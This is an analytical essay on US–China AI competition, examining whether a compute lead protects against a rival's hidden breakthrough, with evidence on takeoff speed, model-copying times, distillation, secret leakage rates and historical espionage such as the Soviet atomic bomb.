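Even if the defenders are right that the method gives A back its whole lead as soon as A can run it, B may already have done something that A can't undo. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

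Bostrom thought that whether one project could gain such an advantage depended largely on how much time separated the leader from its nearest competitor and how long the takeoff lasted, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will probably finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far enough ahead.

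The same comparison applies to the hedge, with A's catch-up time as the gap. The hedge fails if B can turn its method into an advantage that A can't reverse before A catches up. In the earlier illustration, A needed seven months to catch up if it learned of the method at once and 31 months if it took two years to learn of it. If B needs a year to secure its advantage, the hedge works in the first case and fails in the second, although each side has the same chips in both cases.

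Bostrom also offered a rough formula for how fast a takeoff would go:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Byrnes uses the formula to explain how he differs from people who expect language models to take off. They think improvement will get harder but effort will grow even faster, because AI systems will do more and more of the research. He thinks improvement will be easy once someone has the right method. If a takeoff requires enormous effort, much of it compute, B's shortage of chips slows it down and gives A time to copy, but the shortage hardly matters if little effort is needed.

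A rival could do serious damage without coming close to world domination. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies tighten chip controls and stop China from distilling American models, they may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would be "enormously advantageous". China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories released in 2028. In the meantime, advanced models could speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so the lead in AI would produce leads in those fields too. Anthropic also expects a government to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic sells frontier models and lobbies for chip controls, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It does not claim that anyone will win outright, and it warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly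 suggest a finish line.

Anthropic makes this case in favor of a compute lead, so citing it against the hedge is awkward. But if a lead of 12 to 24 months would give the United States so much, a hidden lead of the same length would presumably give China as much. The catch-up time in the illustration is 31 months, which is longer still.

A head start in AI could do lasting harm through cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A laboratory that built such a model in secret could exploit the bugs it found before anyone fixed them. In Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines China erasing Americans' savings by hacking bank and brokerage accounts. He doubts that the United States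 could respond in kind, because China's better AI would also defend Chinese networks.

The leads that outsiders can measure are much shorter. Anthropic said the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", which fits the estimate by 80,000 Hours, and the gap on particular skills can close quickly. Smith reports that the Chinese company Z.ai claimed 84.5% for its GLM-5.3 model on a test of finding security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, though nobody had independently verified the result and Mythos remained ahead overall. Leads of this size have not let either country impose its will on the other. But both sides know about these models, whereas the victim of a hidden breakthrough would not know it needed to patch anything.

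Aschenbrenner adds that retaking the lead may not restore a state's old position. In his view, a lead of one or two years leaves time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months means an arms race with no room for caution. A state whose rival had a private method for a year might retake the lead but still have lost most of its margin.

People who expect the copy to arrive too late would have to reconsider if leads of a year or more kept opening and closing without any lasting change in power. Supporters of the hedge reply, following Heim, that a rival with few chips can run few instances of its AI and so can't exploit a head start very quickly. They can also recommend other protection for the dangerous months, as Palmerston did when he fortified the dockyards. Recommending it means conceding that the hedge is not enough on its own, which many supporters would accept.

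### Insurance for the wrong loss

The hedge is meant to restore a lead in frontier AI, but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that such a lead is what changes the balance of power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers pay off slowly, as they spread through many industries. He argues that the United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century mainly because it spread new ways of making machinery more widely, helped by a large supply of trained engineers, and that being first with the inventions mattered less.

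Several writers on China have come to a related conclusion. Chan thinks Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), he said that China's policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five contests between the two countries. Only one is the race to innovate, and the others include putting AI to work in national security and in the economy. Their view is compatible with worrying about a breakthrough, since Mitre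 also urged the Senate to prepare for a technological surprise.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, questions the idea of a single lead in AI. In *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* he proposes listing the tasks that a given user can do only with an American product and those the same user can do only with a Chinese one. Someone who needs to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission may be better served by a Chinese one, so by this measure each country leads for some users.

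This objection is about the value of the hedge's result, and it applies even if every step of the hedge works. Ding and Chan would have reason to change their minds if a country gained a large and lasting economic or military advantage from better models alone, while its rival used weaker models more widely. Current figures on adoption don't clearly favor China either. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

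Anthropic partly agrees with the objection. It treats domestic adoption as a separate front and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. But the company argues that compute matters there too, because every use of a model takes chips. Supporters of the hedge can also use Ding's history. If a new method needs years to spread through an economy, a rival that has it to itself for seven months gains little from the head start. It is hard to hold both this objection and the previous one at full strength, because the previous one depends on AI changing the balance of power quickly and this one depends on it doing so slowly. They are compatible only if AI has fast effects in a few areas, such as hacking, and slow effects in the rest of the economy.

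Qian's objection is that the officials who would rely on the hedge may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would extend the United States' lead and make it more comfortable about slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was far enough. She concludes that the question is partly psychological, because the lead people want depends on how threatened they feel. Much of the threat rests on mistakes, such as treating a Chinese policy target as an achievement or one scientist's return to China as a brain drain. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She counts fears about Chinese adoption among the beliefs that keep Americans from ever feeling safely ahead, so her argument does not support Ding's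 or Chan's.

For any compute lead, someone can imagine a hidden breakthrough large enough to cancel it, and no test score can rule one out. The hedge would then justify buying more chips indefinitely without ever making a slowdown feel safe. Some of those who raised the alarm also stood to profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and won lucrative defense contracts. Alexandr Wang, who headed Scale AI at the time, was the source of the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 secret chips.

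Qian would be wrong if a government named a sufficient lead in advance, reached it, and then slowed down. Supporters of the hedge can reply that compute is easier to count than secrets, so a chip ratio would be a better target than a feeling of safety. Anthropic names a lead of 12 to 24 months, but in its favorable scenario for 2028 the lead is still growing. Amodei, arguing for a slower pace, wants the lead kept "as large as possible".

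## How fast published methods and visible results are copied

When a developer publishes its method, as DeepSeek did with R1, others mostly have to read, test and retrain to copy it. Copying is better documented in harder cases, where a company showed a strong result but kept most of its method secret.

### The models that followed o1

After OpenAI announced a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, other companies soon released their own reasoning models. Epoch AI's database lists the release dates of four of them.

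| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba (China) | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (United States) | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Magistral Small | Mistral (France) | 10 June 2025 | 271 |

A company may understand a method long before it sells a model that uses it. According to Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor laboratories, which cites word of mouth, Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumor is true, five more months passed before Anthropic's customers could use the result. The essay also suggests that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it in September, so its head start would have been longer than the time counted from the announcement.

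R1 is the most striking of the four because it roughly matched o1's published scores. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 computing operations to train and guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10^25. The tenfold saving is uncertain because Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and spent little extra compute on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before the 130 days began. In GRPO a model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. R1's success therefore came partly from DeepSeek's own earlier research and not only from copying.

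### The reconstruction of AlphaFold 2

A case from biology more clearly separates copying a visible result from copying a published method. AlphaFold 2, built by Google-owned DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It won the CASP14 prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a system they had built from DeepMind's high-level description.

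A team outside DeepMind knew that AlphaFold 2 worked on sets of related protein sequences, used attention (the main mechanism in language models) and had a component that handled rotations in space correctly. They did not know the exact architecture, the training objective or the tricks that made training work. Seven months after the CASP14 protein-structure contest, their system scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Epoch AI estimates that they used about half of DeepMind's training compute, 1.4 × 10^21 operations compared with 3 × 10^21.

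So a rough description was enough to recover much of the performance, and the missing details probably accounted for a good part of the remaining ten-point gap. That could be enough for the hedge, because a side with far more chips can catch up using a crude copy. But the academics already specialised in protein structure, and they knew from a public contest that the problem could be solved.

### Three generations of language models

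A single case may be due to luck. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, looked for a pattern across three periods. For each, they asked how long developers of open models, which anyone can download, took to match the first strong closed model.

The researchers ran most of the tests themselves. For each period they picked benchmarks that defined progress at the time, because a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models once they all do well on it. The early benchmarks cover school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming problems. The latest use long tasks in which a model writes software, searches the web or handles a bank's customers. The researchers set the best result of the period to 100, scored every other model relative to it, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight.

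| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 16 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The 16 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each period. This matches the table if the comparison for the latest period is with Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and matching it took six months, a fall of about 30%. Three periods are also too few to establish a trend. The results depend heavily on the choice of test, too. On DeepSeek's own figures, the January version of R1 was level with o1, but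 on this composite it was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek needed four more months to close the gap.

Benchmark comparisons favor the copier. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by training on tasks that closely resemble it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as the industry standard, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It also suggests that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American competitors. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but the analysts still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

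In the early period, OpenAI was mostly working to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, which gave everyone else time to catch up. But by the time DeepSeek matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had released o3, a better model.

Measuring catch-up time from a model's release also understates it for the hedge, where it starts when the rival first uses a method and so includes all the months before release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for the model behind Fable, if it finished training in mid-February 2026. They mention these delays to answer a different objection, that safety testing now holds American companies back more than it used to.

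Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others then work out what it did. They write that "nothing stays secret forever", though they could only study the secrets that came out.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese model available and find the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. They found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest gap was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

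In a second comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months behind closed models on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The researchers counted an open model as level if measurement error could plausibly explain the difference. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. They warn that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

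The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a larger gap. Its testers placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and said the gap was widening. The Decoder notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap and that the center probably has a political agenda.

Estimates from the last three months of 2026 differ even more. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Both claims could be true, because a gap in scores is a poor measure of how long the weaker model will take to catch up. Two models can be 3%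 apart on a test that both have nearly mastered, and the weaker one may still need half a year to close the gap.

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the most detailed recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. He used a single version of a composite index so that changes to its contents would not distort the comparison. For each open model released since May 2024, he looked for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. Most open models were two to six months behind at release. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

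Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on release day, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, which is the smallest its gap will ever be. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 came out, and Anthropic had already released a stronger successor. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) uses the 93 days in its headline as if Moonshot had needed that long to catch up. It also reports that the model trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Raschka's estimate of two months is shorter than Epoch AI's seven partly because Raschka measures the gap on release days, when it is smallest, while Epoch AI averages over every day, including the long waits between releases.

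The measured gap also depends on which American model a Chinese model is compared with. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models, so the gap is shorter when counted from the better one than from the worse one. The author prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's models and compare the curves, although this can hide a sudden jump, which is the event that matters most for the hedge.

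Seven months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models lag, on average, behind publicly released American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How cheaply followers reach an old level

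Followers also need much less compute to reach a level of capability the leader has already reached than the leader used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tries to measure this reduction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

MIRI's researcher took a level of capability, such as a score of 30 on an index that averages ten common benchmarks, and listed the models that had reached it since 2023. The researcher kept those that had used less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through the amounts they used. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that level. Across this and other levels, the weighted average of the slopes implies a reduction of about 60-fold a year, and the median implies 16-fold. The standard earlier estimate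 was threefold, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

The estimate is fragile. The saving at individual levels ranges from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which one critic took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had made later ones look efficient. When MIRI's researcher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections are harder to dismiss, such as that newer models have had more training on the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training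 to inference, which the calculation leaves out. An earlier team tried much the same approach, found savings between twofold and 400-fold, and put the result in an appendix because they did not trust it.

The researcher's best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold. The critic agreed that threefold was too low. The most useful point for the hedge is that both sides are measuring the access effect, in which followers often catch up with help from the leader's model, rather than how much the leader's own methods improve.

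Suppose a follower had a sixteenth of the leader's training compute, in line with the American compute lead over China. By a rough calculation, it would reach the leader's old level in about 30 months if the compute needed fell threefold per year, 12 months if it fell 16-fold, and 8 months if it fell 60-fold. The average gap of seven months is much closer to the results for the two faster rates. The comparison is loose because the American lead is measured in all compute, not only training compute.

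### Distillation

Distillation is probably the largest single reason why followers save so much. It works like this:

1. The copier writes or collects a large number of prompts and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher.
2. It stores the answers, along with any reasoning steps that the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers. For mathematics it can check the final result, and for code it can run tests.
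4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the stored answers when it receives the same prompts.
5. It may then add reinforcement learning, so that the student also improves by its own trial and error.

Strictly, distillation means training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. A copier with access only to a commercial service can usually train only on the finished text, and current debates call that "distillation" too.

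DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, which were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI converts that into some 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a small amount by the standards of AI training.

| Model | Active parameters | School mathematics competition | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
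| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student lost most of the teacher's ability on the competition, but it still scored 83.9% on an easier set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1. The savings therefore depend a good deal on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed severalfold for the science questions and a hundredfold or more for the easier mathematics. Across several benchmarks, Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training text.

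Distillation has other limits. Student models tend to be good at what the copier asked the teacher about and weaker elsewhere, particularly on factual knowledge. Copiers still have to build their own reinforcement-learning systems if they want a model that works well on long tasks. The teacher's owner can also keep its best models private.

Estimating the benefit in months takes more assumptions. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a sixteenfold compute lead should have put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cancels about six and a half of those months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin and includes the R1 experiments above. The ChinaTalk author suspects that the total benefit of following is larger, because followers also save money by waiting. A company that trains on last season's data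 sets and practice environments may pay a tenth of what the leader paid for them. The author prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider.

Through much of 2026, American companies accused Chinese ones of distilling their models. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. ChinaTalk reports that the three campaigns involved about 16 million exchanges, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax, which mainly targeted coding. If each exchange held around 10,000 tokens, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. In September, Anthropic described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and accused Xiaomi of harvesting its customers' coding sessions.

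GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, says that the Chinese companies denied the accusations or did not comment. Moonshot denied that distillation had improved Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's architecture. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people linked to Moonshot. The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders can't check them. But Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese developers do train on the outputs of ChatGPT and other American models. At least one of the denials is therefore probably false.

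American defenses against distillation may show how much it matters. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99%. Copiers have ways around these defenses. Resellers offer access to Claude through servers outside China, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because the customer has to see the files the model edits and the commands it runs.

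Reuters reports that Z.ai may delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, into 2027, partly because the new defenses have made distillation harder. Moonshot has started to draw on Google's and Meta's models instead. This suggests that both labs relied heavily on distillation. However, new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, November 2026, and also slow Chinese training, so we can't tell from the delays how much each cause contributed.

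### When the copier has more compute

Most of this evidence is about laboratories with less compute copying laboratories with more, but the hedge depends on a state with more compute copying one with less. Epoch AI found that American companies built every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025, and no Chinese laboratory has clearly led since then. American laboratories have therefore not had to catch up with a Chinese leader, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

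Some evidence suggests that Chinese methods reach American laboratories, but it is hard to tell when or how much. ChinaTalk says that China's efficiency innovations spill over to American companies, but does not name a model that uses them. Candidates include GRPO, DeepSeek's sparse attention, and its latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the information a model stores about earlier text. The leading American companies no longer publish enough about their designs for outsiders to tell which of these they use. Epoch AI's essay also mentions unconfirmed suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

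Open American projects are easier to track. In early 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, switched to GRPO for the last training stage of Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek had published the algorithm a year earlier. This is a clear case of an American laboratory adopting a Chinese method, but it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI or Google could move to a new method at full scale, because the model was tiny by frontier standards and the institute does not have a large company's stock of chips.

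The closest substitute for direct evidence is copying among American companies, which have broadly comparable amounts of compute. Anthropic was rumored to need two weeks to respond to o1 and actually took five months. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures suggest that well-equipped rivals can respond within months once a result is public.

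The Chinese lag is not necessarily an upper limit on how long a copier with more compute would take. More compute should speed up the stages that use it, because the copier can try more variants of a half-understood method and train the final model in a larger run. But DeepSeek caught up with o1 using far fewer chips than OpenAI had, and the RoseTTAFold team worked in a university.

But the copiers in these cases had advantages that a state might not have. They could use o1 or Claude every day and probe them for clues. They could buy the same training data later at a lower price, and hire people who had worked for the leader. If a Chinese company released a breakthrough as a downloadable model, American laboratories would have all these advantages and could also examine its parameters directly. They would have almost none of them if a Chinese government laboratory kept the model for its own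 use. A leader can also be slow to copy, as Britain was with steel warships.

### The range of copying times

A competent laboratory can probably produce a first working version of a visible result within weeks or a few months. Alibaba released a reasoning model 77 days after o1-preview, and Anthropic may have had one in two weeks. Matching the original takes longer, with estimates ranging from about four to nine months depending on the test and on when the count begins. The main exception is GPT-4, which Chinese companies took fourteen months to pass. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a shortage of chips may explain much of that delay, and a state with more compute than its rival would not have that problem.

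These times are measured from public release. Companies have held back finished models for two to seven months, so the total is roughly 6 to 16 months from the rival's first use of the method. The earlier illustration assumed that A learned of the method at once, and its seven months are near the bottom of that range.

The range of 6 to 16 months applies to breakthroughs whose results other people could see and usually test. Every copier knew that the result was possible, and most knew roughly what kind of method had produced it. When a rival shows no result, the copier has no reason to start, and the time before it finds a reason adds to the 6 to 16 months.

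## How long an unseen method can stay secret

A rival can learn a method even if the laboratory that found it publishes and releases nothing. Someone who knows the method may change jobs, talk too freely or spy for the rival, and researchers elsewhere may discover it independently. Few people have measured how long this takes, and they have mostly studied ordinary companies.

### What firms report about leaks

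For a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technical information reached rivals. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, describe the firms as a random sample of heavy spenders on research in thirteen major manufacturing industries. Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process. They learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

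Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen analysed answers to similar questions in a 2014 survey of firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Of 423 small and medium-sized firms that did research, 65% said important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said someone had imitated their products or processes in the previous ten years. Far fewer could say how long the imitation took.

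| Time taken | Leak of a research decision (82 firms) | Imitation after market launch (97 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 10% | 11% |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 14% |
| 12 to 18 months | 28% | 31% |
| 18 months or more | 30% | 43% |
| Average | 14.9 months | 19.0 months |

Leaks took about as long on average as in Mansfield's survey three decades earlier, although one might expect digital communication to have sped them up.

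The numbers are rough because managers in trial interviews for the Flemish survey found the question about speed difficult, even when asked only for an estimate. Firms can also report only the leaks they notice, so some secrets may have escaped sooner than their owners thought. Other features of the surveys make leaks look faster than a laboratory relying on the hedge should expect. The averages leave out the 35% of Flemish firms that reported no leak at all. The secrets were commercial, and rivals could buy many of the finished products and take them apart. Firms that did more applied research and development were also more likely to be imitated than firms that did more basic research, and a radically new training method is closer to basic research until a laboratory starts building products with it.

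The secrets that last longest matter more to the hedge than the average duration does. If secrets leaked at a constant rate and lasted 15 months on average, one in five would still be secret after two years.

### Job changes and shop talk

Within one country's AI industry, a secret method probably spreads fastest through people who change jobs. Pilz and colleagues think unpublished efficiency gains now spread mainly this way. How quickly a method leaks depends partly on how many people know it. If each of them has a 1% chance per year of giving it away, the method has a 26% chance of leaking within a year when 30 people know it and a 95% chance when 300 do. Aschenbrenner thought a few dozen people at a laboratory would need the details of a breakthrough, which is close to the 30 in the first case, though more people would presumably learn them as the laboratory put the method to use.

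AI researchers move mostly from China to the United States, according to Qian, and researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI talent in America in 2025. She puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of those at American ones. This flow should help the United States learn Chinese secrets. But the hedge depends on how many people leave Chinese laboratories knowing their unpublished methods, and her figures do not measure that. That number may be small, since DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Some well-known researchers have also taken their knowledge from the United States to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist of Tencent.

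Engineers also trade know-how without changing jobs. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. Staff at ten of the firms regularly swapped unpublished techniques with other companies, sometimes direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone at another firm and then owe that person a favor.

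But the engineers withheld information they judged vital to their own firm, and they expected something of similar value in return for what they shared. One firm that was generally open kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years. The technique earned it an extra $140 a ton at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. The firm lost its advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department. The eleventh company, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and said secrecy was normal among makers of specialty steel.

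The San Francisco parties Heim complained about are presumably the AI version of these telephone calls. A government laboratory that wanted nothing from outsiders would have no reason to join in, and a large breakthrough is the kind of information von Hippel's engineers held back.

Shop talk crosses borders when the hosts allow it. Von Hippel cites a study that asked 102 firms in Ireland, Spain and Mexico about their most significant recent innovation. About 23% of the important information had come from personal contact with apparent competitors, often because a manager had gone to a foreign trade show and been invited to tour a factory. The US National Academies' Cold War report *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) listed eleven overt channels through which technology could reach a foreign power, including joint ventures, trade shows, academic exchanges and published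 papers. The owner of a secret can close most of these by staying at home and publishing nothing, which leaves covert channels such as bribery.

### Espionage and the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known test of how much time spies can save a rival state. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence learned of British plans for an atomic bomb, about four years before anyone used one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British project, was already passing secrets to Moscow, and in 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans were designing their bomb. In June 1945, six weeks before the first American test, he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

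The American test on 16 July 1945 and the attack on Hiroshima in August removed any doubt that such a bomb would work. The American government published an official account of the project that month. Stalin gave the Soviet program whatever it needed and put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of it. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American test.

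The stolen design did little to speed up production. The Americans had needed two years and seven months to get from their first nuclear reactor, in December 1942, to their first bomb. The Soviet program took two years and eight months, from December 1946 to August 1949. It had to find uranium, build larger reactors and extract the plutonium, none of which Fuchs could do for it. Britain had scientists who knew the design from working at Los Alamos, yet it needed more than five and a half years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947.

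The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, but a laboratory that steals a full description of its rival's method would probably need less time. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, while the side with the compute lead already has the chips it needs. The case gives the hedge some support, because knowing the method was of limited use to a state that had not yet built the industry. But the Soviet Union had informants inside the project from early on, and it was copying a bomb that had visibly worked. A state that suspects a hidden breakthrough may have neither advantage.

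Most of the evidence about technology theft also concerns spying on the United States and its allies, whereas the American hedge depends on the United States learning China's methods. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) notes that Soviet efforts often failed and argues that China is better placed because its companies are part of international supply chains and its students and universities take part in research around the world. American spies would have much less help of this kind in a closed Chinese laboratory.

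### How much of the knowledge people can steal

Even a complete set of stolen plans may not be enough if the skill lies in the people who carry them out. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become much harder to copy as they have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but a century later China struggled to build fighter jets as good as American ones, despite its spying. Much of the necessary know-how is tacit and held by whole organisations, so it can't be stolen by copying files.

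Jet engines are a clear example of a technology that is hard to copy. An article in The Washington Post explained that a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre could matter and that China had not mastered the materials or the machining. It also reported an estimate by engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft that the last 10% of the work took 40% of the cost. Stolen information is most useful to a country that has already reached that last stage and lacks one particular answer. China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, so these difficulties delayed it for a long time but did not stop it.

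Training a large AI model is similar in some ways. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, lists training know-how, infrastructure design and data mix among companies' trade secrets. Clusters of thousands of chips regularly break down, and engineers have to keep training runs going when they do. Missing details probably explain part of the gap between AlphaFold 2 and the academics' reconstruction of it.

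Other features make AI easier to copy than a jet engine. Code doesn't have to be machined to precise tolerances, and a copied program is identical to the original. Researchers can often test a small version of a method in days, whereas an aircraft engine needs years of trials. How much tacit knowledge a copier needs therefore depends on what it obtains. Using a stolen model file takes very little, and using the full training code takes somewhat more. A copier with only a former employee's description has to work out most of the details itself.

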